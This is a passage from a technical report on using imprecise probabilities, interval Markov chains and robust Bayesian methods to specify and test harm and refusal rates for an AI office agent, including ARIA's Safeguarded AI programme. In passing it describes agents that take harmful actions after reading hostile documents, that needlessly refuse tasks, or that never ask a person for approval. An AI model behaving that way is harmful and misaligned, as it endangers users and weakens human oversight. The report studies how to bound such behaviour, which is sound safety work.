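Suppose a safely completed task costs the company nothing, a needless refusal costs 1 unit and a harmful action costs 100. If *s*, *r* and *h* are the probabilities of the three outcomes, the expected cost per task is *r* + 100*h*. Its bounds are the solutions to a linear program:

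minimize or maximize *r* + 100*h*, subject to *s* + *r* + *h* = 1, 0.90 ≤ *s* ≤ 0.99, 0.01 ≤ *r* ≤ 0.08 and 0 ≤ *h* ≤ 0.001.

The distributions that satisfy these constraints form a thin four-sided region, and a weighted sum always reaches its extremes at corners.

| Done safely | Needlessly refused | Harmful action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
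| 0.920 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.919 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

The expected cost is therefore between 0.01 and 0.18 per task. Sangalli and colleagues use a shortcut in one of their proofs that avoids listing the corners. It starts every outcome at its lower bound, which uses 0.91 of the probability and leaves 0.09 to distribute. The highest expected cost comes from giving as much of the 0.09 as possible to the highest-cost outcome, then to the next. Harmful actions get 0.001, refusals get 0.07, and safe completions get the remaining 0.019. The lowest expected cost comes from starting with the lowest-cost outcome, which here can take all 0.09.

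The figure of 0.18 is not a forecast. It is the highest average cost that an agent could run up while staying within the specification, and harmful actions account for 0.10 of it even though they occur at most once in 1,000 tasks. A company that finds 0.18 too expensive has learned that its specification is more lenient than it intended. (Comparing two agents whose cost ranges overlap takes a separate decision rule.)

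### A specification that no agent can meet

Suppose two teams at the company each write part of the specification. The product team wants the agent to complete at least 97% of tasks safely. The safety team, which wants a cautious agent, asks for needless refusals on at least 4%. Either demand could be met alone, but meeting both would require at least 970 safe completions and 40 needless refusals, a total of 1,010 outcomes, in every 1,000 tasks.

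Someone who pays 0.97 for a contract that pays 1 on safe completion, and 0.04 for a contract that pays 1 on refusal, has spent 1.01. At most one of the contracts will pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose at least 0.01. If a specification sets these prices as lower probabilities, no amount of training or testing will produce an agent that complies, because the probabilities of safe completion and refusal can't sum to more than 1.

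Lowering the two demands by a total of 0.01 would remove the contradiction, but the only distribution that satisfied them would then have a harm rate of exactly zero, which no test could confirm. To allow a harm rate of up to 0.001, the teams have to lower the demands by a total of 0.011. Quaeghebeur proposes a general procedure for lowering bounds until they are coherent. It can have many equally valid results, such as 0.959 and 0.04 or 0.97 and 0.029 here, so the teams would still have to negotiate.

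### Why lower probabilities need not add up

After the correction, the company's three lower probabilities still add up to 0.929 and the upper ones to 1.071. These sums need not equal 1. Safe completions are at their lowest, 0.919, when refusals are at their highest, so no single distribution has all three outcomes at their lower bounds.

The lower probabilities of safe completion and refusal add up to 0.929, but the lower probability that one or the other happens is 0.999, because the upper probability of harm is 0.001. Someone who subtracted the sum of the two lower bounds from 1 would conclude that the specification permits harm on up to 7.1% of tasks, 71 times the real limit. If two events can't both happen, the lower probability that one or the other happens is at least the sum of their lower probabilities, and it may be much more. Destercke and colleagues give the correct formula for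 ranges on single outcomes. The lower probability of an event is either the sum of the lower bounds of the outcomes in it or 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds of the outcomes outside it, whichever is larger.

Adding bounds can also give too wide a range for an expected value. Walley imagines two tosses of a fair coin, where the second result may depend on the first in an unknown way. The probability of at least one head is between 1/2 and 1, and the probability of two heads is between 0 and 1/2. The expected number of heads is the sum of these two probabilities, so adding their bounds gives a range from 1/2 to 3/2. But each toss has a 1/2 probability of heads however the two are related, so the expected number is exactly 1.

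### When the numbers are requirements

When the company writes that the probability of harm must not exceed 0.001, it isn't offering to sell contracts on harm at that price, so nobody could take its money if its bounds were inconsistent. The threat of a sure loss gives people a reason to keep their beliefs consistent, so it applies to a range of estimated probabilities but not to a range of permitted ones.

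The tests still work, because each has an equivalent that doesn't involve prices. Quaeghebeur shows that a set of bounds avoids sure loss exactly when some single distribution satisfies them all. For a specification, this means that some pattern of behavior would meet every requirement, though engineers may not be able to build an agent that behaves that way. Coherence becomes a check for bounds that have no effect. If the company deleted the 0.90 from its specification, exactly the same agents would comply. Leaving it in could still cause trouble, because a developer who aimed for 90% would break one of the other limits.

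A bound can be coherent and still be redundant. The upper limit of 0.99 on safe completions is coherent because an agent with 1% refusals and no harmful actions would reach it, but the floor on refusals already implies it. One can find redundant bounds by deleting each in turn and checking whether the natural extension of the others restores it. If the company deletes the whole range for safe completions, the other two ranges imply 0.919 to 0.99, so it needs only those two.

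The argument from prices can't justify the numbers in a requirement. A person's lower probability reflects how much they would stake given what they know, and evidence can show that it was a poor choice. Even for beliefs, coherence is only a minimum standard. Miranda separates the consistency of a model from its fit with the evidence, and notes that Walley thought coherence might be too weak to capture all that rationality requires. A requirement has no evidence to fit, and coherence doesn't determine the limit. The company could set it at 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01, and the specification would be consistent each time.

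Prices would matter again if someone insured the company against harmful actions. Suppose the vendor offers to pay the company 100 units for every harmful action in return for a premium of 0.1 per task. The vendor breaks even at a harm rate of 0.001, so the offer is some evidence that it believes its agent meets the limit, though it might also be willing to take a loss to win the sale.

### What ranges cannot express

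A range limits one outcome at a time. The company might also want the agent to err by refusing far more often than by doing harm. It could require harmful actions to be at most a tenth as common as refusals, but this would add nothing here because the specification already keeps harm at or below 0.001 and refusals at or above 0.01. Requiring at most a hundredth would tighten the specification. An agent that refuses 1% of tasks could then do harm on at most 0.01% of tasks, while one that refuses 8% could do harm on at most 0.08%.

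No set of ranges is equivalent to this rule. On the triangle, the limits of a range are lines parallel to a side, but this rule has a boundary that isn't parallel to any side. The tightest ranges that include every distribution obeying the rule are 0.9192 to 0.99 for safe completions, 0.01 to 0.08 for refusals and 0 to 0.0008 for harm. These ranges also allow an agent that refuses 1% of tasks and does harm on 0.08%, which is eight times as much harm as the rule allows.

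A lower prevision can state the rule directly. Walley expresses "A is at least *c* times as probable as B" by requiring a lower prevision of at least zero for a gamble that pays 1 if A happens and loses *c* if B happens. Here the gamble pays 1 on a refusal and loses 100 on a harmful action. Under the ranges alone, its lower prevision is 0.01 − 100 × 0.0008 = −0.07, so the ranges don't guarantee the rule.

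An agent can meet a limit on the ratio simply by refusing more tasks. With a harm rate of 0.05%, an agent would fail if it refused 3% of tasks and pass if it refused 5%. A limit on expected cost avoids this problem. If the company caps the cost at 0.12 per task, an agent that refuses 8% of tasks may do harm on at most 0.04%, while one that refuses 2% may do harm on up to the full 0.1%. The cap leaves the ranges for refusals and harm unchanged and rules out only some combinations of the two.

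Converting comparisons into probability ranges also loses information. In one of Walley's examples, a person judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgments imply ranges of 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. But the ranges alone allow a win to have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which contradicts the second judgment. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower prevision of 0 under the original judgments and −1/6 under the ranges.

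Bounding groups of outcomes as well as single ones adds no information when there are only three outcomes, because a bound on any two is equivalent to a bound on the third. It does add information when there are more, but the number of bounds soon becomes unmanageable. For ten outcomes, a range on each takes 20 numbers, and lower probabilities on every group take 1,022. Even then, the bounds can't express ratios or cost limits.

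Ranges are easier to write and to check by hand than a credal set, but the ranges drawn from a credal set include every distribution in it and often others. These extra distributions make an estimated range cautious, because they can make a good agent fail but can't make a bad one pass. They make a permitted range too lenient, because each one is a kind of behavior that the company meant to forbid.

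## When does a system that acts over many steps satisfy an interval specification?

So far the limit of 0.001 has applied to a whole task. But an agent works in steps, such as reading a message or sending a reply, and it is often easier to set or test a limit for one step than for a task that might take hundreds. The company then needs to know what its limits on steps imply for the whole task, and how to tell whether an agent complies when its behavior changes during the task.

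### A limit on every step

If each step has at most a 0.001 probability of harm, the chance of harm over *n* steps is at most 1 − 0.999ⁿ, by the same formula as for repeated tasks. That is about 1% over 10 steps and 9.5% over 100. To keep a 100-step task within the company's limit of 0.001, the limit per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

At each step, the probability of harm must be at most 0.001 given whatever has happened so far. The steps don't have to be independent, but an average of 0.001 over all steps is not enough. Suppose 2% of an agent's steps come after it has opened a hostile document, and it does harm on 5% of those steps and none of the others. Its average is 0.001 per step, but it has a 40% chance of doing harm over ten steps in a row after opening a hostile document.

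Both ends of an estimated range compound over many steps. If the chance of harm per step could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.003, the chance of harm over 100 steps could be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

### Interval Markov chains

A single limit for every step is crude, because sending a file to an outsider is riskier than reading one. A Markov chain is a more detailed model, with a set of states and a probability for each move between states. These probabilities depend only on the current state. An interval Markov chain gives each move a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

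*Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) introduced the idea as a way to write specifications, labelling each move with a set of allowed probabilities. Later researchers used the same notation for estimated ranges rather than permitted ones. For instance, *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) is meant for systems whose probabilities engineers can only approximate from data.

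In this small specification for the office agent, the agent reads and plans in the "working" state. From there it may turn to an email, which it sends in one step, or to a file, which it must find before sharing. To keep the chain small, needless refusals count as safe endings.

| From | To | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.5 |
| Working | Email | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Working | File | 0.1 to 0.4 |
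| Email | Harm | 0 to 0.001 |
| Email | Safe ending | 0.999 to 1 |
| File | Sharing | 1 |
| Sharing | Harm | 0 to 0.002 |
| Sharing | Safe ending | 0.998 to 1 |

### Finding the worst case

To find the upper probability of harm for a task, one works backwards, using the highest probability of harm with one step left to find the highest probability with two steps left, and so on. At each state, the calculation uses the shortcut from the previous section, which assigns every move its lowest permitted probability and then assigns the remainder to the most dangerous destination.

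| Steps left | Email | File | Sharing | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00145 |
| No limit | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0018 |

With two steps left, turning to a file can't lead to harm in time, so the worst case favors email: 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004. With three steps left, a file is twice as dangerous as an email, and the worst case switches:

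0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0011.

As the number of steps grows, the figure rises towards 0.0018. A company that wrote these ranges without doing the calculation would allow nearly twice its own limit for a task.

One can also run the calculation in reverse, leaving a number in the specification unknown and finding every value that meets the requirement. *Parametric Verification* (André, Knapik and colleagues, 2019) introduces such methods. If *x* is the highest permitted probability of harm when sharing a file, the worst case for a whole task is 0.8*x* + 0.0002 as long as *x* is at least 0.001. To meet the requirement, the company would have to lower *x* from 0.002 to 0.001.

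### A fixed value, or a new one at each visit

The agent can return to the working state several times in one task, and there are two ways to read the ranges when it does. On the first reading, each range contains one fixed but unknown value, which applies at every visit. Dutreix and Coogan call this an uncertain Markov chain. On the second, the value may change from visit to visit and may depend on everything that has happened so far. They call this an interval Markov decision process. (Other authors use that name for models in which the system also chooses between actions.)

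Bart, Delahaye and colleagues proved in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) that the two readings give the same highest and lowest probabilities of *ever* reaching a given state. In the example, the worst case with no limit on steps is to favor files at every visit. An agent with fixed probabilities can do that too, so both readings give 0.0018.

A deadline can separate them. Suppose a person reviews every task after three steps, and the company wants the probability of harm before the review to be at most 0.001. Engineers would write this as P≤0.001 [F≤3 harm] in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a standard language for such requirements. If the values may change, the worst agent favors files at first and emails on its second visit, which gives the 0.0011 in the table. If they are fixed, the worst agent favors files both times, which gives

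0.4 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00095.

The specification guarantees the requirement on one reading and not on the other.

Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, prefer to let the values change between visits to a state, because the calculation is easier and is often intractable with fixed values. Letting the values change can only widen the bounds, so the result is conservative. It also suits language models better, because a model's output depends on all the text in its context, which is longer on the second visit than on the first. A fixed value would make sense only if the states recorded everything that affects the agent's behavior.

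Neither reading can link one range to another. Hashemi and colleagues describe a network of sensors in which every sensor's messages have the same unknown probability of getting lost. Ordinary intervals would let that probability differ from sensor to sensor. They would also let the office agent's error rates for emails and files vary separately, even if one flaw caused both kinds of error. Bart and colleagues study chains in which the same unknown can appear in several ranges, which solves this problem but makes the calculations harder.

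It also matters whether a range starts at zero. Suppose a company requires an agent that runs indefinitely to ask a person for approval at some point. If the probability of asking is between 0.0001 and 0.1 at every step, the agent is certain to ask eventually. If it is between 0 and 0.1, the agent may never ask. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a system is easier when every possible move has a lower bound above zero, because methods for ordinary Markov decision processes carry over. Otherwise, checking becomes a game against an opponent who can remove moves. Testers who have never seen an agent ask for approval face the harder case, since their estimated range starts at zero.

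### Satisfaction and refinement

An agent can satisfy an interval specification without having the same states as the specification. For example, the agent that reaches 0.0011 in three steps has two working states, a first look and a second look. On the first look, it turns to an email with probability 0.1 and a file with probability 0.4, and otherwise moves on to the second look. On the second look, it turns to an email with probability 0.4 and a file with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays there. The specification has only one working state, but if both looks count as that state, the probability of every move is within the specified range.

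Bart and colleagues give the general definition. A system satisfies a specification if one can match its states to the specification's states under these conditions:

- The two starting states match.
- Matched states have the same label, such as "harm".
- If a system state *t* matches a specification state *s*, the total probability of moving from *t* to states that count as *s*′ lies within the range for moving from *s* to *s*′.

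In symbols, the last condition is

Σ p(*t*, *t*′) × δ(*t*′, *s*′) ∈ I(*s*, *s*′),

where the sum runs over the system's states *t*′, p is the system's own probability and I is the specified range. The fraction δ lets one system state count partly as one specification state and partly as another, and any two states with a positive fraction must match in their turn. The stricter definition, which goes with fixed values, requires the system to have exactly the specification's states. The agent with two looks would fail it.

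One specification refines another if every system that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Lowering the limit for sharing files from 0.002 to 0.001 is a refinement, so an agent that meets the new specification needs no further tests against the old one. Jonsson and Larsen define refinement this way, as one set of systems containing another. *Modal Specifications for Probabilistic Timed Systems* (2013) calls it "thorough" refinement and distinguishes it from versions that compare two specifications state by state. Comparing the numbers alone can mislead, because Hashemi and colleagues show that two states with quite different ranges can allow exactly the same distributions. The same thing happened with the company's limit of 0.90, which was in effect 0.919.

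A system is accepted if its estimated range lies within the permitted one, which is the simplest form of refinement. For an agent that acts over many steps, the testers would put their estimated ranges into one interval chain and the company's permitted ranges into another, then check that the first refines the second. This test is demanding because an agent can fail it on a harmless detail, such as turning to emails slightly too often. A company that cares only about total harm could instead calculate the upper probability of harm from the testers' chain and compare it with 0.001.

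An agent that acts over many steps can sometimes satisfy a contradictory specification by avoiding the situations where the contradiction applies. Suppose the product and safety teams' impossible demands, 97% safe completions and 4% needless refusals, applied only to legal work. No agent that ever did legal work could comply. But if the specification allowed a probability of zero for starting legal work, an agent could comply by never doing any, and the contradiction would in effect ban legal work without anyone intending it.

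### Verifying a real model

A language model is a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far, but the number of states makes the chain hard to check. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) avoids this problem by using a very small model, a version of GPT-2 with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The model writes a list of manufacturing operations from a description of a machine part, and only 7,840 descriptions are possible.

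For each description, the program follows the possible outputs token by token. It stops following any token with a probability below 0.5%, and any output whose total probability falls below one in 10,000, but it records the probability it sets aside. For that description, the model's true probability of producing an output with some property must lie between the total probability of the outputs found to have it and that total plus everything set aside. This interval has no sampling error.

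The team built 37,554 such chains, covering eight versions of the model, and ran 262,878 checks. One version, trained on only 15% of the data, scored 100% on its test set but gave more than 9% of its probability to outputs it would never produce if it always chose the most probable token. Not all of these outputs are wrong, but in versions trained on less data, the most probable of them put the manufacturing steps in a forbidden order.

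For a limit on harm, the probability set aside has to count as harmful. Spieker and colleagues warn that finding no violation does not prove that there is none. Certifying a limit of 0.001 would require the probability of harm found and the probability set aside to total less than 0.001, but the program's default setting can drop a single token with nearly five times that probability. The program can go back and follow the largest branches it dropped, which narrows the interval but takes more computation.

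An office agent has far too many possible texts for this, so engineers would have to group its steps into a few states and estimate the probabilities from records of its work. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a program that does so, reports intervals for the estimates, and tests whether a Markov chain fits the records. On seven sets of controlled records, the fitted chains' predictions of the share of runs that would succeed within a given number of steps were off by at most 0.053. That is useful for comparing success rates, but an error of 0.053 is 53 times the office agent's limit on harm. The method also assumes that every state has some chance of failure. In a chain with four working states, a state that the agent had left 100 times without failing would get an estimated failure probability of 1/106, or about 0.9%.

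Work of this kind on agents is rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents' behavior, included only one study that treated safety as a probability. None of the surveyed studies used PCTL and the usual PCTL-checking software to check a language-model agent's plans.

### Bounds on harm in ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to put such bounds into the specifications of AI systems that act in the physical world. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) made the original case for the programme. Ordinary tests try a finite list of prompts and provide little evidence about other prompts. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a limit for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. That amounts to a limit on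 the upper probability of harm. One suggested specification caps the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

The thesis called for one framework that covers both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. (The name refers to the economist Frank Knight.) Dalrymple's reason was that some sets of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so there is no obvious way even to spread probability evenly over them. The structure proposed in the appendix is close to a credal set, except that the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, to allow for processes that never finish. (Researchers working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of distributions, arrived at much the same structure independently.)

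The plan was to build "gatekeepers". AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people would audit it. Other AI systems would search for a proof that a controller stays within the limit in that model, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. This is a version of "guaranteed safe AI", a framework that Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others published in 2024. The framework combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, and it grades verifiers by how much they establish. Besides proofs, Dalrymple's updated thesis accepted estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that the method searches for the worst case.

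ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the programme stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for this work, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that £18 million meant for training models would instead go to software tools for modelling and proof. The programme also stopped relying on an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, which now looked less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

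The second thesis keeps the same approach to specifications, with upper bounds on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, both kinds of uncertainty, and machine-checkable proofs. It also lists "imprecise probabilistic models" as one direction for extending formal verification, so this extension remains a goal that the programme has not yet achieved.

### When the model of the world is wrong

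The main objection to this approach is that a proof applies only to the model. In the first section, an office where one task in 50 contained a trap had a harm rate of 0.0021. If the engineers who wrote the small chain above had never thought of traps, that office would exceed their proven maximum of 0.0018 even though the proof was correct.

Dalrymple and Ammann accept this point in their ARIA theses. Dalrymple describes the audited model as the "root of trust" for the whole guarantee, and Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier to produce. Wider ranges help when engineers know about a risk but not its size, but not when the model omits a state that nobody thought to include.

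One reply is that tests also depend on assumptions, such as the mix of tasks, and test reports often omit them. In a formal model, the assumptions are written down where an auditor can find and dispute them. ARIA's other reply is to keep checking after deployment. Software would compare incoming data with the model and flag anything that doesn't fit, and a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over when the main one could no longer be verified. This works best when trouble builds up gradually, but the first sign that the model was wrong may be a harm that has already happened, such as a leaked file.

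The strength of the objection depends on the application. Dalrymple wanted early projects in areas that scientists already understand well and can predict, such as electricity grids. An office agent is a much worse candidate, because strangers write much of what it reads and some of them are hostile. The company could still verify the software around the agent. A proof that no file can leave the company without a manager's approval depends on the code rather than on what strangers write, although managers can approve the wrong file.

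## How do the bounds change as evidence comes in?

The company's estimated range for the office agent's harm rate should change as the agent completes more tasks. The usual way to update it is robust Bayesian analysis, which starts from a class of priors and applies Bayes' rule to each one. The range normally narrows as results come in, but two well-known exceptions, inertia and dilation, limit what a specification can require of testers.

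### Updating every prior

Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines its subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. These inputs include the statistical model and the losses attached to mistakes, but most of the work concerns priors. In the procedure described in *Bayesian Robustness* (Ruggeri, 2018), an analyst chooses a class of priors that fit what is known, updates each with the data, and reports the smallest and largest answers. If the gap between them is small, the choice of prior hardly matters. If it is large, *Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Insua and Ruggeri, 2000) advises narrowing the class with further information or collecting more data.

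In an earlier example, the agent's harm rate was either 0 or 0.002, depending on whether the model had a flaw, and the engineers knew only that the chance of the flaw was between 0.1 and 0.9. A flawed agent gets through *n* tasks without harm with probability 0.998ⁿ. If *c* is the prior chance of the flaw, Bayes' rule gives its chance after *n* clean tasks as

*c* × 0.998ⁿ / (*c* × 0.998ⁿ + 1 − *c*).

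This rises with *c*, so the engineers need to update only the two extreme priors.

| Clean tasks | Chance of the flaw | Mean harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% to 90% | 0.0002 to 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 1.5% to 55% | 0.00003 to 0.0011 |
| 3,000 | 0.03% to 2.2% | 0.0000005 to 0.00004 |

The upper bound on the mean rate drops below the limit of 0.001 after 1,098 clean tasks. A single harmful action would also end the disagreement among the priors, since every prior would then give a rate of 0.002, which is above the limit.

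Walley's theory reaches the same answers through prices. Imagine buying a gamble *f* on the understanding that the deal is off unless an event B happens. Walley's generalized Bayes rule sets the buying price at the number μ for which

L(B × (*f* − μ)) = 0,

where L is the lower prevision and B counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the lower probability of B is above zero, exactly one price satisfies the equation. It equals the smallest expected value of *f* after one has updated every distribution in the credal set.

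### Choosing the class of priors

The range depends on the class of priors as well as the data. In an example of Berger's that Ruggeri uses, an expert thinks a quantity is as likely to be positive as negative and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. Both a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, fit these beliefs. If a measurement is 1, the two priors give similar estimates, 0.69 for the normal and 0.52 for the Cauchy. If it is 10, the estimates are 6.87 and 9.80.

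One popular class starts from the prior that the engineers would pick if they had to pick one, and allows for some error in it. This is the ε-contamination class:

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + ε*q*.

Here π₀ is the chosen prior, *q* is any distribution from a permitted set, and ε reflects how uncertain one is about π₀ (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989, *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*). In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) studied the range of posterior probabilities that the class produces.

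Suppose the engineers choose a beta prior for the harm rate with parameters 1 and 999, which has a mean of 0.001, then set ε at 0.1 and let *q* be any distribution. After 3,000 clean tasks, the chosen prior alone gives a 1.8% chance that the rate is above 0.001, while the priors in the whole class give chances from 1.3% to 4.0%. The 4.0% comes from a *q* that puts all its probability just above the limit, which nobody would seriously believe. Ruggeri counts the class with an arbitrary *q* among those that are easy to compute but "useless". Sivaganesan and Berger instead require *q* to have a single peak.

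With classes of this kind, the bounds can widen after a surprising measurement. Ruggeri gives an example with a standard normal prior and 10% arbitrary contamination. A measurement of 2 puts the estimate between 0.93 and 1.45, but a measurement of 6 puts it between 2.61 and 8.48. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, describes this as typical of classes built around one central prior when the data conflict with that prior. The widening is a useful warning that the chosen prior may be wrong.

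Contamination can also describe a change in the mix of tasks. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) uses it for data whose source may shift after training. Suppose tests have established a harm rate of 0.0002 on the office's usual work, but up to 1% of future tasks may be of an unknown kind. The upper probability of harm is then 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01, or about 0.0102, ten times the limit. Further tests on the usual work would barely lower this upper probability.

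### The imprecise beta model

Pericchi distinguishes two ways to interpret a class of priors: either each prior should be believable by itself, or only the class as a whole has to make sense and its members are just a means of producing bounds. Walley's imprecise beta model fits the second interpretation and gives a simple range for a failure rate.

A beta prior for the harm rate works like a record of earlier tasks. Write its parameters as *st* and *s*(1 − *t*), so that it counts as *s* imaginary tasks, of which a fraction *t* were harmful. After *k* harmful actions in *n* real tasks, the mean harm rate is

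(*k* + *st*) / (*n* + *s*).

Someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to favor any value of *t*. Walley's model fixes *s* and lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1, so the mean runs from

*k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

At the lower end all the imaginary tasks were harmless, and at the upper end all were harmful. (The version for three or more outcomes is the imprecise Dirichlet model. It gives the same formula for each outcome, with *k* as that outcome's count.)

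| Test result | Range with *s* = 1 | Range with *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 harmful in 3,000 | 0 to 0.00033 | 0 to 0.00067 |
| 1 harmful in 1,000 | 0.0010 to 0.0020 | 0.0010 to 0.0030 |
| 100 harmful in 100,000 | 0.00100 to 0.00101 | 0.00100 to 0.00102 |

The last two rows are the two vendors from earlier, and the ranges now tell them apart.

These are ranges for the *mean* rate, or equivalently for the probability that the next task goes wrong. They show how much the answer depends on the prior, but not how far the true rate might be from the mean. The second vendor's range is only 0.00002 wide, although its 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.0008 to 0.0012. A company that cares about the true rate should use the upper probability that the rate exceeds 0.001. After 3,000 clean tasks, that probability is 5% with *s* = 1 and 20% with *s* = 2. With *s* =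 2, it takes about 4,740 clean tasks to reach 5%.

The choice of *s* therefore determines how much evidence it takes to overcome ignorance. After *n* tasks, the width of the range is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so it falls to one half when *n* = *s*. For a limit of 0.001 on the mean, each additional unit of *s* requires about 1,000 more clean tasks, as does each harmful action during testing. The usual suggestions for *s* are 1 and 2. The class with *s* = 2 includes the prior that spreads probability evenly over all rates, and the class with *s* = 1 includes the Jeffreys prior, another standard "ignorance" prior.

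Test results can't determine *s*, and a vendor would prefer 0.5. Carr's complaint that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number is partly justified here. The model's advantage is that the arbitrary choice is one visible number, which the company can write into the specification before testing begins.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Safety engineers often want only the unfavorable end of the range. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others developed, starts with a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and is worst for the claim under assessment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) contrasts this with robust Bayesian analysis, which measures the gap between the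 best and worst answers. With the conservative method, the assessor checks whether the worst answer is still acceptable, much like this report's rule for accepting a system.

Early versions of the method dealt with software such as nuclear protection systems and assumed tests without any failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to cars, whose tests can include crashes. The assessor has confidence θ that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is no higher than an engineering goal *g*, and also believes that no car's rate can be below some very low floor, because tyres and engines fail. The assessor wants to show that the rate is at most *b*, which is higher than *g*.

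If the test miles are free of fatalities, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal, because clean miles favor that rate less than any lower one. It puts the rest just above *b*, because clean miles have the most trouble ruling out a rate that only barely exceeds the bound. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least

θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

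Zhao and colleagues compared this with a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that used classical statistics. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, and the goal was for the cars to be 100 times safer. The table shows how many fatality-free miles are needed to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

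| Method | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics (RAND) | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

For the office agent, with a goal of 0.0001 and a limit of 0.001, the same formula requires about 830 clean tasks with 90% prior confidence and 5,710 with 10%. (The two kinds of 95% confidence mean different things, and the next section deals with the classical kind.)

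Much therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. They have in mind cars with a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A rule that no file leaves the company without approval might justify similar confidence. The language model has no comparable record, and a vendor who claims 90% prior confidence without one is assuming most of the conclusion.

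A failure changes the worst prior. Suppose the office agent takes one harmful action, and the assessor's floor for the harm rate is one in a million. In the worst prior, the 90% probability then moves from the goal down to the floor, because an agent at the floor would almost never have done harm. The number of tasks required rises from 830 to about 7,700. With a floor of one in 10 million, it would be about 10,000, so allowing for an even safer agent makes approval harder.

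Updating the system raises a similar difficulty. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask how much testing a new version needs after the old one has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, whereas confidence in the new version rests only on the comparison with the old one. This is awkward for AI developers, who change their models often.

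A prior is "worst" only for a particular claim. The worst prior for the claim that the rate is below 0.001 may be too favorable to the claim that the next 1,000 tasks will go well. Zhao and colleagues warn that borrowing a worst prior from another question always errs on the side of optimism. Salako and Muhammad add that small departures from independence between tasks can matter a great deal. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which record a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An office log that recorded both needless refusals and leaked files as "failure" would have this defect.

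### Inertia: a range that never narrows

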